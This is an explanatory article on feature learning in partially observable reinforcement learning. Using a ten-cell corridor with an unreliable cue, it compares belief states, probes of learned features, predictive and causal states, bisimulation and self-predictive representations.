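# Disentangled and causal representations as criteria for good features in partially observable reinforcement learning

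## Partial observability, features and the three things features are for

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns how to act by trial and error. The agent is a program that receives observations from an environment and sends back actions, for example to steer a robot or play a video game. After each action it also receives a number, the reward, and its aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Nobody tells it which action was right, and an action may lead to reward only many steps later.

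The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that the current state and action fix the probabilities of what happens next, so that knowing how the agent got there would add nothing. (Control theorists more often write the next state as a function of the present state and action plus a random disturbance, as Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues explain in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026). The underlying problem is the same.)

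A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy maximises the expected sum of rewards, where a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The largest sum that an agent can expect from state s is the value of that state, V(s), and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

So the value of a state is the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. Many learning algorithms estimate either V or the value of each action in each state, and then pick the action with the highest estimate.

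### When the agent cannot see the state

This all assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. A robot in an office building often doesn't, because one corridor looks much like another. The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models such cases. Karl Johan Åström studied the general problem in 1965, and operations researchers worked on it for decades before *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) presented it to artificial intelligence researchers. A POMDP keeps the states, actions, transitions and rewards and adds a set of observations. When action a leads to state s′, the agent receives an observation o with probability O(o | s′, a) and never receives s′ itself.

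The *true state* is the set of environment variables that, together with the action, determines the probabilities of what happens next. The *history* is everything the agent has observed and done so far: o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, up to the latest observation. In a POMDP, a single observation does not fully identify the state (*State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), so the best action generally depends on the whole history.

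An agent that reacts only to its latest observation does the same thing in every place that looks the same, which Kaelbling and colleagues call "hardly a promising approach". Choosing at random among several actions helps a little, because it gets the agent out of loops in which a fixed reaction would trap it, but the agent needs memory to do well.

### A corridor with an unreliable cue

An agent in a corridor of ten cells illustrates these definitions. The tenth cell is a junction with one arm to the left and one to the right. One arm, equally likely to be either, holds a reward of 1, and the other holds nothing. In the first cell, the agent reads a cue that correctly indicates the rewarded arm 80% of the time. The corridor wall is equally likely to be any of eight colours, independently of which arm holds the reward, and its colour stays the same for the whole episode (one run from start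 to finish).

The agent can go forward, back, left or right. Forward and back move it one cell and never fail. Left and right end the episode at the junction and do nothing elsewhere in the corridor. Any action in the first cell, the entrance, takes the agent into the second cell. It cannot return to the entrance, so it gets exactly one reading of the cue per episode. After that, it sees only the wall colour and whether it is at the junction.

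| Variable of the true state | Possible values | What the agent sees of it | Bearing on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 1 to 10 | whether it is the junction; the cue marks cell 1 | turning pays only in cell 10 |
| Rewarded arm | left, right | one reading in cell 1, right 80% of the time | decides which turn pays |
| Wall colour | eight colours | the colour itself, at every step | none |

That makes 10 × 2 × 8 = 160 true states. At the junction the observation is, for instance, "red wall, junction", whichever arm holds the reward. An agent without memory therefore earns 0.5 on average however it turns, and randomising does not help. An agent that remembers the cue and follows it earns 0.8, and no agent can do better. (These figures leave out the discount, which here only gives the agent a reason not to dawdle.)

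The pieces of this example come from standard test problems. Bram Bakker introduced the T-maze, a corridor with a cue at the start and a choice at the end, to reinforcement learning in 2001. It is still used today, and *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) includes a version with a hallway of length ten, a reward of 4 for the correct side and a penalty of 0.1 for the wrong one. The irrelevant wall has a close precedent in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026), where the first observation shows the cue together with a texture unrelated to the task, and the corridor is up to 80 cells long. For a cue with R equally likely values, that paper gives the required memory as log₂ R bits throughout the corridor, which is one bit for two arms. The wall colour is three bits, so an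 agent that stores its whole first observation stores three times as much irrelevant information as relevant.

Both of those mazes have a perfectly reliable cue. The cue here is 80% reliable so that the agent has a degree of uncertainty to track.

### The belief and its update

The *belief* is the probability distribution over true states given the history. It assigns to each state s a number b(s), and the numbers sum to 1. When the agent takes action a and then observes o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

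b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum predicts the next state by moving the old probabilities along the transitions to the states the action may have led to. The factor O(o | s′, a) then corrects the prediction by giving more weight to the states in which the observation was likely. Dividing by the denominator, which is the overall probability of the observation, makes the new values sum to 1.

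Before the first observation in the corridor, sixteen states are possible (cell 1, two arms, eight colours), each with probability 1/16. Suppose the agent then sees a red wall and a cue that reads "left". The fourteen states with other colours drop to zero. Of the two that remain, the one with the reward on the left gave this reading with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. As the two started out equal, the belief in "left" is

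0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

As the agent walks, each step moves both possibilities one cell along. The agent is certain to see a red wall under either possibility, so the correction changes nothing, and the belief in "left" is still 0.8 at the junction.

If the agent could take a second, independent reading and it agreed with the first, the belief would rise to 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94. In odds, one reading gives 4 to 1, and a second that agrees multiplies this by 4, to 16 to 1. A second reading that disagreed would divide the odds by 4, returning them to even.

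When moves can fail, the agent's belief also shifts as it moves. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four cells in a row, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. The agent starts out equally likely to be in cell 1, 2 or 4. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities of those cells are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Not seeing the goal is evidence about the agent's location, and most of the probability ends up on cell 4, just past the goal.

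The same paper's tiger problem shows why an agent should keep a whole distribution and not just the most probable state. An agent stands before two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the door with the reward gives 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent may also listen, which gives −1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. After one sound, opening the door more likely to be safe has an expected return of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is worse than the −1 for listening again. The best long-run policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other, when the agent's belief that the tiger is on that side is about 0.97. In the corridor the agent cannot take a second reading, so its choice at the junction depends only on which arm is more probable. It can still use the 0.8 to work out how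 much reward to expect.

The belief keeps everything in the history that matters for acting well, so it is called *sufficient*. Two histories that lead to the same belief have the same probabilities for all later observations and rewards, whatever the agent goes on to do. The best attainable value of an action after a history therefore depends on the history only through the belief. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) starts from this identity. Sufficiency also lets one treat beliefs as the states of a new, fully observable decision process and apply the Bellman equation to it.

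### From beliefs to learned features

But a learning agent can rarely compute its belief, for two reasons given in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024). The update uses T and O, which an agent that learns from experience does not know. Even with a known model, tracking the belief takes a lot of computation. A naive update for the corridor runs through a 160 × 160 transition table at every step, and realistic problems have far more states, or continuous ones. Keeping the raw history instead is also impractical, because it grows with every step.

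What agents do in practice is keep some summary of fixed size and update it as they go. If z is the summary, the rule has the form

zₜ₊₁ = φ(zₜ, oₜ₊₁, aₜ),

where φ needs no model of the environment. The simplest summary is a window of the last few observations and actions. In the corridor a window of five observations has lost the cue by the time the agent reaches the sixth cell, and even a window of ten fails if the agent takes a single step back on the way. A recurrent neural network learns φ from data. At each step it combines its previous internal numbers with the newest observation and action, and Lambrechts and colleagues point out that this has the same form as the belief update, which also needs only the old belief, the action and the new observation. Agents that store notes outside the network fit the same scheme: *Belief Memory* (2026) treats existing external memories as approximations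 of the belief.

An agent's *representation* is the function that maps its history or observation to the numbers its policy and predictions use. Each of these numbers is a *feature*. In the corridor, a feature might hold the cue reading, the number of cells walked, or some blend of cue, distance and colour that no person would think of. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the representation to reduce errors, whether or not people can name the resulting features. This raises the question of what makes one set of features better than another.

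In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) say that the main role of a representation is to promote future learning, and they set three aims for it.

The first aim is reuse, which means that features should serve many predictions, not just the one that produced them. Their example is an agent that picks up objects in a room where new objects keep arriving. If it already has features for "red" and "cup", it can describe a red cup without learning anything new. In the corridor, features that hold only the cue reading carry over to a second maze with the same cue, but they are useless in a task where the wall colour marks the rewarded arm.

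Sample efficiency, the second aim, means that the agent needs little experience to reach a given performance. Suppose an agent keeps a table of the reward from each turn in each situation and needs ten trials to fill each entry. If its only feature at the junction is the cue reading, it has two situations and two turns to try, so it needs 40 episodes. If it uses both cue and colour, it has sixteen situations and needs 320 episodes. Wang and colleagues relate sample efficiency to the learning algorithm. An agent that updates after every step learns from a run of very similar observations, and each update can disrupt what it has learned about other situations. Features of which only a few are active at a time limit this disruption because each update changes only a few weights. The same features might not improve sample efficiency with a different learner.

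The third aim is computational efficiency, both in computing the features and in learning and acting with them. An agent that maintains a full belief over 160 states makes the same turn at the junction as one that stores a single cue reading, but it needs far more computation.

These aims can conflict. Dropping the wall colour from the features reduces the experience and computation needed for the present task, but the features then can't be reused in a task that depends on wall colour.

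### The proposal

In a footnote to the three aims, Wang and colleagues mention that features can also be judged by how well they capture the true state. Researchers have considered this criterion for partially observable settings, especially where the true state is compact. The footnote also mentions two related ideas, a compact set of *disentangled* features and *causal* features, and cites a survey by Lesort and colleagues. Wang and colleagues write that such features could help with all three aims but "may not be necessary to achieve them". They don't pursue the question further because their own experiments use fully observable tasks.

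In the corridor, features capture the true state if one can recover the cell, the rewarded arm and the wall colour from them. They cannot fully capture the arm, because the history does not reveal it with certainty, so the most they can encode is the 0.8 probability. Disentangled features would represent each of the three variables in its own feature or block of features. Causal features would match variables that are causally related to actions, later states or reward, such as the cell, which the agent's moves change, and the arm, which determines which turn is rewarded.

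An agent does not always need features that capture the whole true state to do as well as possible on a single task. One that stores only the cue reading, walks until it sees the junction and then turns in the direction the cue indicated scores 0.8, the most any agent can, even though it keeps no count of cells and no record of colour. Those features would not help the same agent with a new task that rewards stopping in the fifth cell, while features that captured the whole true state would already contain the count.

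The proposal therefore leaves two questions open. The first is exactly what each criterion requires, since features can meet one and fail another. For example, a code that mixes cell, arm and colour together may capture as much of the true state as one that separates them, without being disentangled. The second is how well meeting a criterion predicts that features will be reusable, save samples and save computation. The answer may differ for each of these three aims.

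## Judging features by how well they capture the true state

*State Representation Learning for Control* (Lesort, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2018) surveys methods that learn features for robots and similar agents without using the true state, which is "unknown but assumed to exist". Each method learns a function from the history to K numbers that are meant to resemble the true state. Because the true state can't serve as a training signal, the methods train on substitute tasks, such as reconstructing the observation from the features, predicting the next features from the current ones and the action, or working out which action the agent took between two observations.

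Lesort and colleagues cite a 2015 review by Böhmer and colleagues that sets four conditions for a good state representation. The representation should be Markovian, meaning the agent can choose its action from the current features alone. It should represent the true value of the current state well enough for the agent to improve its policy. It should let the agent generalize learned values to unseen states with similar futures. Finally, it should have few dimensions, so that estimates need little data.

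Features can meet the four conditions, as the survey words them, without capturing the true state. The corridor agent that keeps only the cue reading and a flag for the junction is an example. Its two features are enough to choose every action. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of following the cue is 0.72 in the ninth cell and 0.34 in the second. The features are identical in these two cells, but the agent can still learn that going forward is better than going back. What it learns between red walls also applies unchanged between blue ones. The features are not Markov in the stricter sense, because the chance that the next step reaches the junction depends on the missing cell number.

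The survey also says that a good representation is sufficient, efficient and minimal, and cites Achille and Soatto (2017), in *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning*, who give exact definitions. Write x for the history, z for the features and y for whatever the task requires the agent to know. The mutual information I(a; b) is the number of bits by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. Features are sufficient for the task if

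I(z; y) = I(x; y),

so that nothing the history reveals about y is lost. They are minimal if I(x; z) is as small as it can be among sufficient features.

In the corridor, let y be the rewarded arm, which has 1 bit of uncertainty at the start. A reading that is right 80% of the time leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so it provides 0.28 bits of information about the arm. At the junction, a feature that holds only the reading is sufficient and keeps 1 bit of information about the history. Adding the wall colour raises that to 4 bits but adds no information about the arm, so the larger set is sufficient but not minimal. Achille and Soatto call a variable like the colour a nuisance, meaning that it affects the observations but is independent of the task. They prove that sufficient features computed by a fixed function of the history are as insensitive to nuisances as possible exactly when they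 are minimal.

Small here refers to information, not to the number of dimensions. One number from 0 to 159 can hold everything the corridor agent could usefully remember:

z = 16 × (cell − 1) + 2 × (colour − 1) + reading,

with the colours numbered 1 to 8 and the reading 0 for left or 1 for right. This code has a single dimension but 7.3 bits, whereas the reading and the junction flag have two dimensions and at most 2 bits. Lesort and colleagues lean towards counting dimensions: they compare minimality to the assumption that only a few properties of the world matter and that a low-dimensional state therefore exists. By "efficient" they mean easy to work with, for instance because each feature holds a separate factor, and the packed number is certainly not that.

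The methods in the survey often use more dimensions than the true state has. One used eight for an inverted pendulum, whose state has only two, the angle and the angular velocity. Extra dimensions can make the substitute training objectives easier to meet.

These definitions conflict with the criterion that features should resemble the true state. The best features for choosing an arm omit the wall colour, even though it is part of the true state.

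### When each observation reveals the state

How well features can capture the true state depends on what the observations reveal. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) named the easiest case the block Markov decision process. It has finitely many hidden states and actions, and possibly infinitely many observations. The only difference from other POMDPs is the assumption that each observation can come from only one state. The observations therefore fall into separate blocks, one per state, and there is a perfect decoding function f* that maps each observation to the state that produced it.

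Suppose the corridor agent had a camera, each cell had its number painted on the floor, and an arrow on the wall always pointed to the rewarded arm. Changes in light would make every image different, but each image would still belong to one of 160 blocks. Capturing the true state would then mean learning f*, and the agent would need no memory.

An agent can learn such a decoder without labels. In the method of Du and colleagues, a function takes an observation and predicts which previous state and action led to it. The prediction that minimizes squared error is a list of probabilities, one for each pair of previous state and action, and this list is the same for every observation of the same state. Grouping observations with similar lists therefore groups them by state, and the decoded states serve as labels for the next step of the episode. The method can't separate two states with identical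 lists, but this never happens when actions have deterministic outcomes, because each pair of state and action then leads to only one next state. The groups are numbered arbitrarily, so group 17 may be "cell 4, red wall, reward on the left", and a fair score of how well the groups match the true states must not depend on the numbering.

Du and colleagues concede that the block assumption looks severe, but defend it as necessary for efficient learning when the reward may depend on the hidden state in any way.

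### When the history leaves the state uncertain

The original corridor violates the assumption because even the full history does not determine which arm holds the reward. The features should therefore capture the belief rather than the true state.

A belief over |S| states has at most |S| − 1 free numbers, because its probabilities sum to 1. For the corridor, that upper limit is 159. The agent's moves never fail, so it always knows the cell and the colour, and is uncertain only about whether the left arm has probability 0.8 or 0.2. Any belief it can reach after the first observation can therefore be described by three numbers: the cell, the colour, and the probability it assigns to the left arm's value being 0.8. If moves sometimes failed, the agent would also need a probability for each of the eight cells between the entrance and the junction, so seven free numbers would replace the single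 cell number.

A compact true state does not guarantee a compact belief. Ten hidden yes-or-no variables make 1,024 states, and a belief over them can take up to 1,023 numbers to specify. Ten probabilities are enough if the history leaves the variables independent, but a single observation such as "an odd number of these are true" makes them dependent. When the state is continuous, the belief is a probability density, which Achille and Soatto describe as infinite-dimensional in general. An exception is a linear system with Gaussian noise, where a Kalman filter summarises the belief exactly with a mean and a covariance matrix, which are N + N² numbers for an N-dimensional state.

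Comparing features with the actual state also doesn't measure how well they represent uncertainty. A feature that records "left" and one that records "left, with probability 0.8" both identify the arm 80% of the time. In the tiger problem, an agent needs that probability to decide whether to open a door or listen again. It is better to compare features with the belief, which a simulator can compute when its transition and observation probabilities are available. Lambrechts and colleagues did this by measuring the mutual information between a network's memory and the belief.

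### Decoding from a few recent observations

In many environments, the last few observations reveal the state even though a single one does not. An image of a cart on a track shows its position but not its speed. If two images 0.1 seconds apart show the cart at 1.20 and 1.25 metres, its speed is 0.5 metres per second. In general, some function must map the last m observations, and the actions between them, to the true state. The agent can then treat each window of observations and actions as one large observation and learn to decode the state from it, much as in a block process.

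The number of possible windows grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible observations and four actions, there are up to 10³ × 4² = 16,000 different windows of three observations, and each further step multiplies that number by 40. Achille and Soatto similarly object that enlarging the state with past states until it becomes Markovian may make it too complex to handle. Noise also prevents exact decoding. If each position of the cart can be off by one centimetre, the speed can be off by 0.2 metres per second, and the agent needs more images or some representation of its uncertainty.

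The corridor doesn't meet the condition even with a perfect cue, because the single reading can drop out of a window of any fixed length. If every third cell had a perfect cue, any three consecutive observations would reveal the arm as long as the agent kept walking forward. An agent that moved back and forth between two cells without a cue would lose that information.

### Scoring the match

According to a survey by Lesort and colleagues, most researchers test features by letting an agent learn a task with them. This is slow, and the results vary between runs and between learning algorithms. A reliable answer takes many runs, which are seldom possible on a real robot. The survey therefore also describes scores that compare the features directly with the true state.

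One of them looks at nearest neighbours. It takes an observation, finds the k other observations whose features are closest to it, and averages the squared distances between their true states and its own:

KNN-MSE = (1/k) Σ ‖s̃ − s̃′‖²

Here s̃ is the true state behind the chosen observation, and s̃′ runs over the true states behind its neighbours. Lower scores are better. If the agent is in cell 5, the score is (1 + 1)/2 = 1 when the observation's two nearest neighbours come from cells 4 and 6, and (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5 when they come from cells 2 and 9.

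This score depends on the units of the true variables. Suppose the rewarded arm is coded as 0 or 1. If the features don't retain the cue, neighbours from other episodes have the other arm half the time, which adds 0.5 to the score. If the features keep the reading, the mismatch still adds 0.32, because two episodes with the same reading differ in the rewarded arm 32% of the time. The agent needs the cue to do better than guessing, but remembering it improves the score by only 0.18, while mistaking a cell for an adjacent one worsens the score by 1.

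Regression avoids this problem by scoring each variable separately. Researchers train a second model, usually called a probe, to predict the true variables from the features, and then test it on unseen data. The probe can be linear, a weighted sum of the features, or nonlinear, such as a small neural network. Computing the correlation between single features and single variables is simpler, but it can badly understate what the features hold. For example, suppose the two features are "cell + reading" and "cell − reading", with the reading now coded as −1 or 1. If all cells are equally frequent, the first feature's correlation with the rewarded arm is only 0.20. A linear probe that uses both features can subtract one from the other to recover the reading exactly and reach 0.6, the most that an 80% cue allows. A low correlation may therefore mean only that the features mix their variables, which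 is a matter of disentanglement.

Linear probes can also understate how much information a feature contains. In the packed number from 0 to 159, the cue reading is "right" if the number is odd and "left" if it is even. The correlation between the number and the reading is only about 0.01, so a linear probe can barely predict the reading, while a nonlinear probe that learns to tell odd from even recovers it perfectly.

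When a linear probe can't recover the state from the features but a more flexible probe can, it isn't obvious which result to believe. The features contain the information, but a policy that computes a weighted sum of them can't use it, and a more flexible policy would have to learn the same transformation as the probe. A strong enough probe also makes the criterion useless for telling good features from bad ones. In a block process every image determines its state, so such a probe scores 100% on the raw pixels, and no learned features could do better. A useful check is to train the same probe on the raw observations and see how much harder it is to predict the state without the features.

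Even a high score on a sensible probe may not predict behaviour well. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested generative models on game playing, logic puzzles and navigation. The models did well on existing tests of whether they had learned the underlying world, but stricter tests showed that their world models were far less coherent than those results suggested. Such models can fail on tasks that differ only slightly from ones they handle. These were not reinforcement learning agents, but it is easy to overinterpret a high probe score for an agent in the same way.

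Another problem is that all these scores count every true variable, whether or not it matters. The table shows how accurately the best possible probe could recover each variable of the corridor from each of three sets of features when the agent walks straight to the junction.

| Features | Cell | Rewarded arm | Wall colour | Average accuracy | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue reading, junction flag | 20% | 80% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 0.8 |
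| Cell, colour | 100% | 50% | 100% | 83.3% | 0.5 |
| Cue reading, cell, colour | 100% | 80% | 100% | 93.3% | 0.8 |

The agent that forgets the cue captures more than twice as much of the true state, on average, as the agent that remembers the cue, but it earns no more reward than it would by guessing. Researchers could give the arm a larger weight, but they would then be judging the features by how useful they are for a particular task. The weights would have to change for a later task in which the colour marks the reward.

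Comparing features with the true state requires knowing the true variables. In practice these come from a simulator, because outside one there is usually no complete record of the true state. This is one reason most of the experiments in the survey are simulated.

### Whether a compact true state exists

Judging features this way assumes that there is a true state small enough to capture. Many researchers doubt that this holds outside of test problems. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022) aims at long-lived agents in "a vastly more complex world", and Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton have developed this idea into the big world hypothesis. According to a summary by Amii (2023), the institute where Javed presented it, the hypothesis is that in many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and the agent cannot represent the best policy or value function even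 with infinite data.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent that is part of its world must be smaller than that world, so it cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. This undermines the belief as a target too. Bayes' rule starts from a set of possible worlds and discards those that the evidence contradicts, but such an agent can't hold even one complete and correct candidate.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument formal. It considers worlds like Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its neighbours. Such a grid can run any computer program, including one that learns. The learning program occupies a finite part of the grid. The paper proves that, however large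 the program is, its environment is a POMDP with infinitely many states, so a full belief would need infinitely many numbers.

An agent that can't learn its whole world should keep adapting to the part it is in. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) makes this a requirement for test environments, in which the best agent of limited capacity should never stop learning. Suppose a building has 1,000 corridors, and in half of them the cue is reversed and points to the wrong arm 80% of the time. An agent can remember the types of ten corridors. It spends 100 episodes in one corridor before moving to another at random, and needs ten episodes to learn a corridor's type. If it learns the types of ten corridors and then stops, it earns about 0.50 per episode. If it overwrites an old type whenever it enters a new corridor, it earns about 0.77. Both agents remember the types of ten corridors out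 of 1,000, so they would get the same score for capturing the true state.

The usual reply is that an agent does not need the whole state, only a compact approximation that is good enough for its purposes. Achille and Soatto observe that a driver need not model how every surface reflects light in order to decide whether to steer right. They propose to trade accuracy against size by minimising

H(y | z) + β I(x; z),

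where H(y | z) is the uncertainty about the task that remains given the features, and β is the price of each bit that the features keep. At the corridor's junction, keeping nothing costs 1, keeping the cue reading costs 0.72 + β, and keeping the reading and the colour costs 0.72 + 4β. The reading is worth storing if β is below 0.28, and the colour never is.

The formal result of Lewandowski and colleagues does not refute this reply. It shows that the world contains more than the agent can store, but not that what the agent leaves out matters for reward. It does matter in their own setting, where they measure an agent by how well it keeps learning to predict its own increasingly complex behaviour. Javed's claim that the best policy itself is out of reach is a more direct challenge, but it covers many problems rather than all, and it does not specify how much reward a good approximation would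 lose.

However, when memory is limited, the features that most closely approximate the belief may not serve the agent best. In *Learning in a Small/Big World*, Leung compares the best ways to learn with limited memory. In a small world, where the number of states is small relative to the memory, the best learner is almost Bayesian. Otherwise it can differ considerably, and habits such as ignoring correlations between pieces of evidence, which are never optimal in a small world, can be optimal.

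Coarser features also have an advantage when data are scarce. *Task-Driven Discrete Representation Learning* (Vuong, 2025) analyses prediction tasks, outside reinforcement learning, in which the features can take only M values. A smaller M lowers the best accuracy possible with unlimited data, but the number of examples the analysis requires for a given margin of error is proportional to M². An agent with little experience may gain by merging states that it could, in principle, tell apart. A list of the true variables does not show which states are safe to merge, because that depends on what the agent has to predict or decide.

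## Coarser states that suffice for prediction or for action

An agent can treat two histories as the same state when nothing it has to predict or decide depends on the difference between them. Different purposes therefore give different states, even within one environment. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) sorts learned world models by purpose and concludes that a useful model's state fits the task rather than preserving the most information. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments, but the distinctions it draws on have exact definitions, and the corridor is small enough to count the states that each definition requires.

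### Predicting observations

In 2001 Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed defining a state by predictions of what the agent can observe, without mentioning hidden variables. Singh, James and Rudary (2012) give the general theory in *Predictive State Representations*. A *test* is a sequence of future actions and observations, and its prediction p(t | h) is the probability of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions after history h. In the corridor, one test is to go forward five times and see a red wall each time and the junction only on the fifth step. It is certain to succeed if the agent is in the fifth cell and the wall is red, and it fails otherwise.

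Now imagine a table with a row for every history and a column for every test. The table is infinite, but it may have a finite rank k, which means that some set of k columns yields all the others as weighted sums. The tests in those columns are the *core tests*, and a predictive state representation stores only their k predictions. When the agent takes action a and observes o, it updates the prediction of each core test q by

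p(q | h, a, o) = p(aoq | h) / p(ao | h),

where aoq is the test that starts with a and o and continues with q. Both terms on the right are predictions of tests, so the agent can compute them from the numbers it already stores.

A POMDP with k hidden states produces a table of rank at most k, because each row is an average of k rows, one per hidden state, weighted by the belief. A predictive state therefore never needs more numbers than there are hidden states, and it can need fewer. Singh and colleagues cite a process constructed by Herbert Jaeger that has a table of rank 3 but that no finite set of hidden states can reproduce.

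*Causal states* group histories into classes instead of describing them by numbers. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2019) defines two histories as belonging to the same causal state exactly when they give the same probabilities for all future observations under every course of action. No coarser grouping predicts the observations equally well. (The name comes from computational mechanics, a branch of physics, and causal states differ from causal features.) The current causal state, the next action and the next observation determine the next causal state, so an agent that knows its starting causal state can always work out its current one. However, there can be infinitely many causal states, for example when moves sometimes fail and each attempt slightly changes the agent's belief.

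The corridor has 80 causal states, one for each combination of cell and colour. These states omit the cue reading because no later observation depends on it. An agent whose features predict every future observation perfectly may therefore earn only 0.5.

Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, prove that a predictive state does not always determine the reward. In their example, an agent moves along a row of five cells and is rewarded for picking up a load at one end and for delivering it at the other. It can see whether it is at the loading end, the unloading end or in between, but not whether it is carrying the load. There are ten hidden states, but five core tests are enough to predict observations because the load doesn't affect them. The reward does depend on the load, so no function of the predictive state can reproduce it. Baisero and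 Amato found the same problem in many standard test problems, where the best linear approximation of the reward often changed the task so much that the resulting policy was useless.

Predicting the reward as well solves this problem. Zhang and colleagues do so by treating the reward as part of the observation. The corridor then has 160 causal states, because the reading changes the chance that a left turn is rewarded from 0.2 to 0.8. Predictions of observations and reward together are always sufficient for acting well. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) derives a converse: agents that do well on certain prediction tasks must hold such predictions.

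### Predicting reward and the next state

The 160 causal states still separate red walls from blue ones, a distinction that *bisimulation* removes. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same expected reward and the same probability of moving into each class of bisimilar states. The definition refers to itself, but one can compute the classes by starting with all states in one class and splitting any class whose states differ in expected reward or in these probabilities, until none do.

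In the corridor, the reward causes the first split. At the junction, a left turn gives an average reward of 0.8 after one reading and 0.2 after the other, and no action elsewhere gives any reward, so there are three classes, two at the junction and one for all other cells. The ninth cell then splits off because going forward from it leads to the junction, and it splits in two because the two readings lead to different junction classes. The same happens to the eighth cell, and so on back to the entrance. The colour never causes a split, so the result is 20 classes, one for each combination of cell and reading.

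Zhang and colleagues illustrate bisimulation with a dishwashing robot, which can treat two kitchens as the same if they differ only in their wallpaper. They prove that two histories in the same causal state are always bisimilar. They also describe causal states as the coarsest bisimilar grouping, but this is true only if bisimilar states must match in observations as well as rewards. If only rewards must match, the corridor's coarsest grouping has 20 classes instead of 160, and a robot that can see the wallpaper has more causal states than its task needs.

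Exact matches are rare in learned models, so researchers also use a graded version, the bisimulation metric:

d(s₁, s₂) = maxₐ [ (1 − γ) |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + γ W(s₁, s₂, a) ]

W is the distance between the two distributions over next states, itself measured with d. The values of two states differ by at most d / (1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.9, the distance between a red and a blue wall is 0. The distance between the two readings at the junction is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so their values could differ by up to 0.6. Their values are equal, at 0.8 each, but the metric rightly gives them a nonzero distance because they require different turns.

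Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, apply these ideas to features that a network computes from the history. Let z = φ(h) be the features now, and z′ the features one step later. They define four conditions:

- Reward prediction: E[r | h, a] depends on the history only through z.
- Next-feature prediction: P(z′ | h, a) depends on the history only through z.
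- Next-observation prediction: P(o′ | h, a) depends on the history only through z.
- Step-by-step update: z′ is a function of z, a and o′.

Features are *self-predictive* if they meet the conditions for reward and next features, and *observation-predictive* if they meet the conditions for reward, next observation and update. The coarsest self-predictive features in the corridor have the same 20 classes as bisimulation, and the coarsest observation-predictive ones have 160 classes.

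The update condition accounts for most of those 160. If a network could recompute its features from the whole history at every step, 32 classes would be enough to predict the next observation and reward. There would be one class for each combination of eight colours and four situations: before the ninth cell, in the ninth cell, at the junction with one reading, and at the junction with the other. Features that the agent updates step by step must also record the cell count and the reading, although neither affects the next observation or reward for most of the walk.

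Next-feature prediction is worthless by itself. Features that never change predict themselves perfectly, and training can drift towards this solution. The reward condition rules it out. So does training the same features to give the right value for each action, because the reward then follows from the values:

E[r | h, a] = Q(z, a) − γ E[ maxₐ′ Q(z′, a′) ]

Q(z, a) is the value of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. An agent that already learns values therefore needs only one more training objective to learn self-predictive features, and it does not need a separate reward model.

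### Preserving only values or actions

Features can be coarser still if they only have to preserve the optimal value of every action. In the corridor, the two readings have equal values until the agent reaches the junction, so they need separate classes only there. With a discount, the nine other cells each have a different value, which makes 11 classes. If the features only have to preserve the best action, three classes are enough: go forward, turn left and turn right.

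| What the features must preserve | Classes | What separates them | Can the agent update them step by step? | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future observations | 80 | cell, colour | yes | 0.5 |
| Future observations and reward | 160 | reading, cell, colour | yes | 0.8 |
| Reward and next features | 20 | reading, cell | yes | 0.8 |
| Optimal value of every action | 11 | cell, and reading at the junction | no | 0.8 |
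| Best action | 3 | forward, left or right | no | 0.8 |
| Best action, with updates | 4 | reading, whether at the junction | yes | 0.8 |

Ni and colleagues prove that the definitions form a chain of implications. Observation-predictive features are self-predictive, self-predictive features preserve optimal values, and features that preserve optimal values preserve the best action. None of these implications holds in reverse. Features that predict observations without the reward are not in the chain, as the first row of the table shows.

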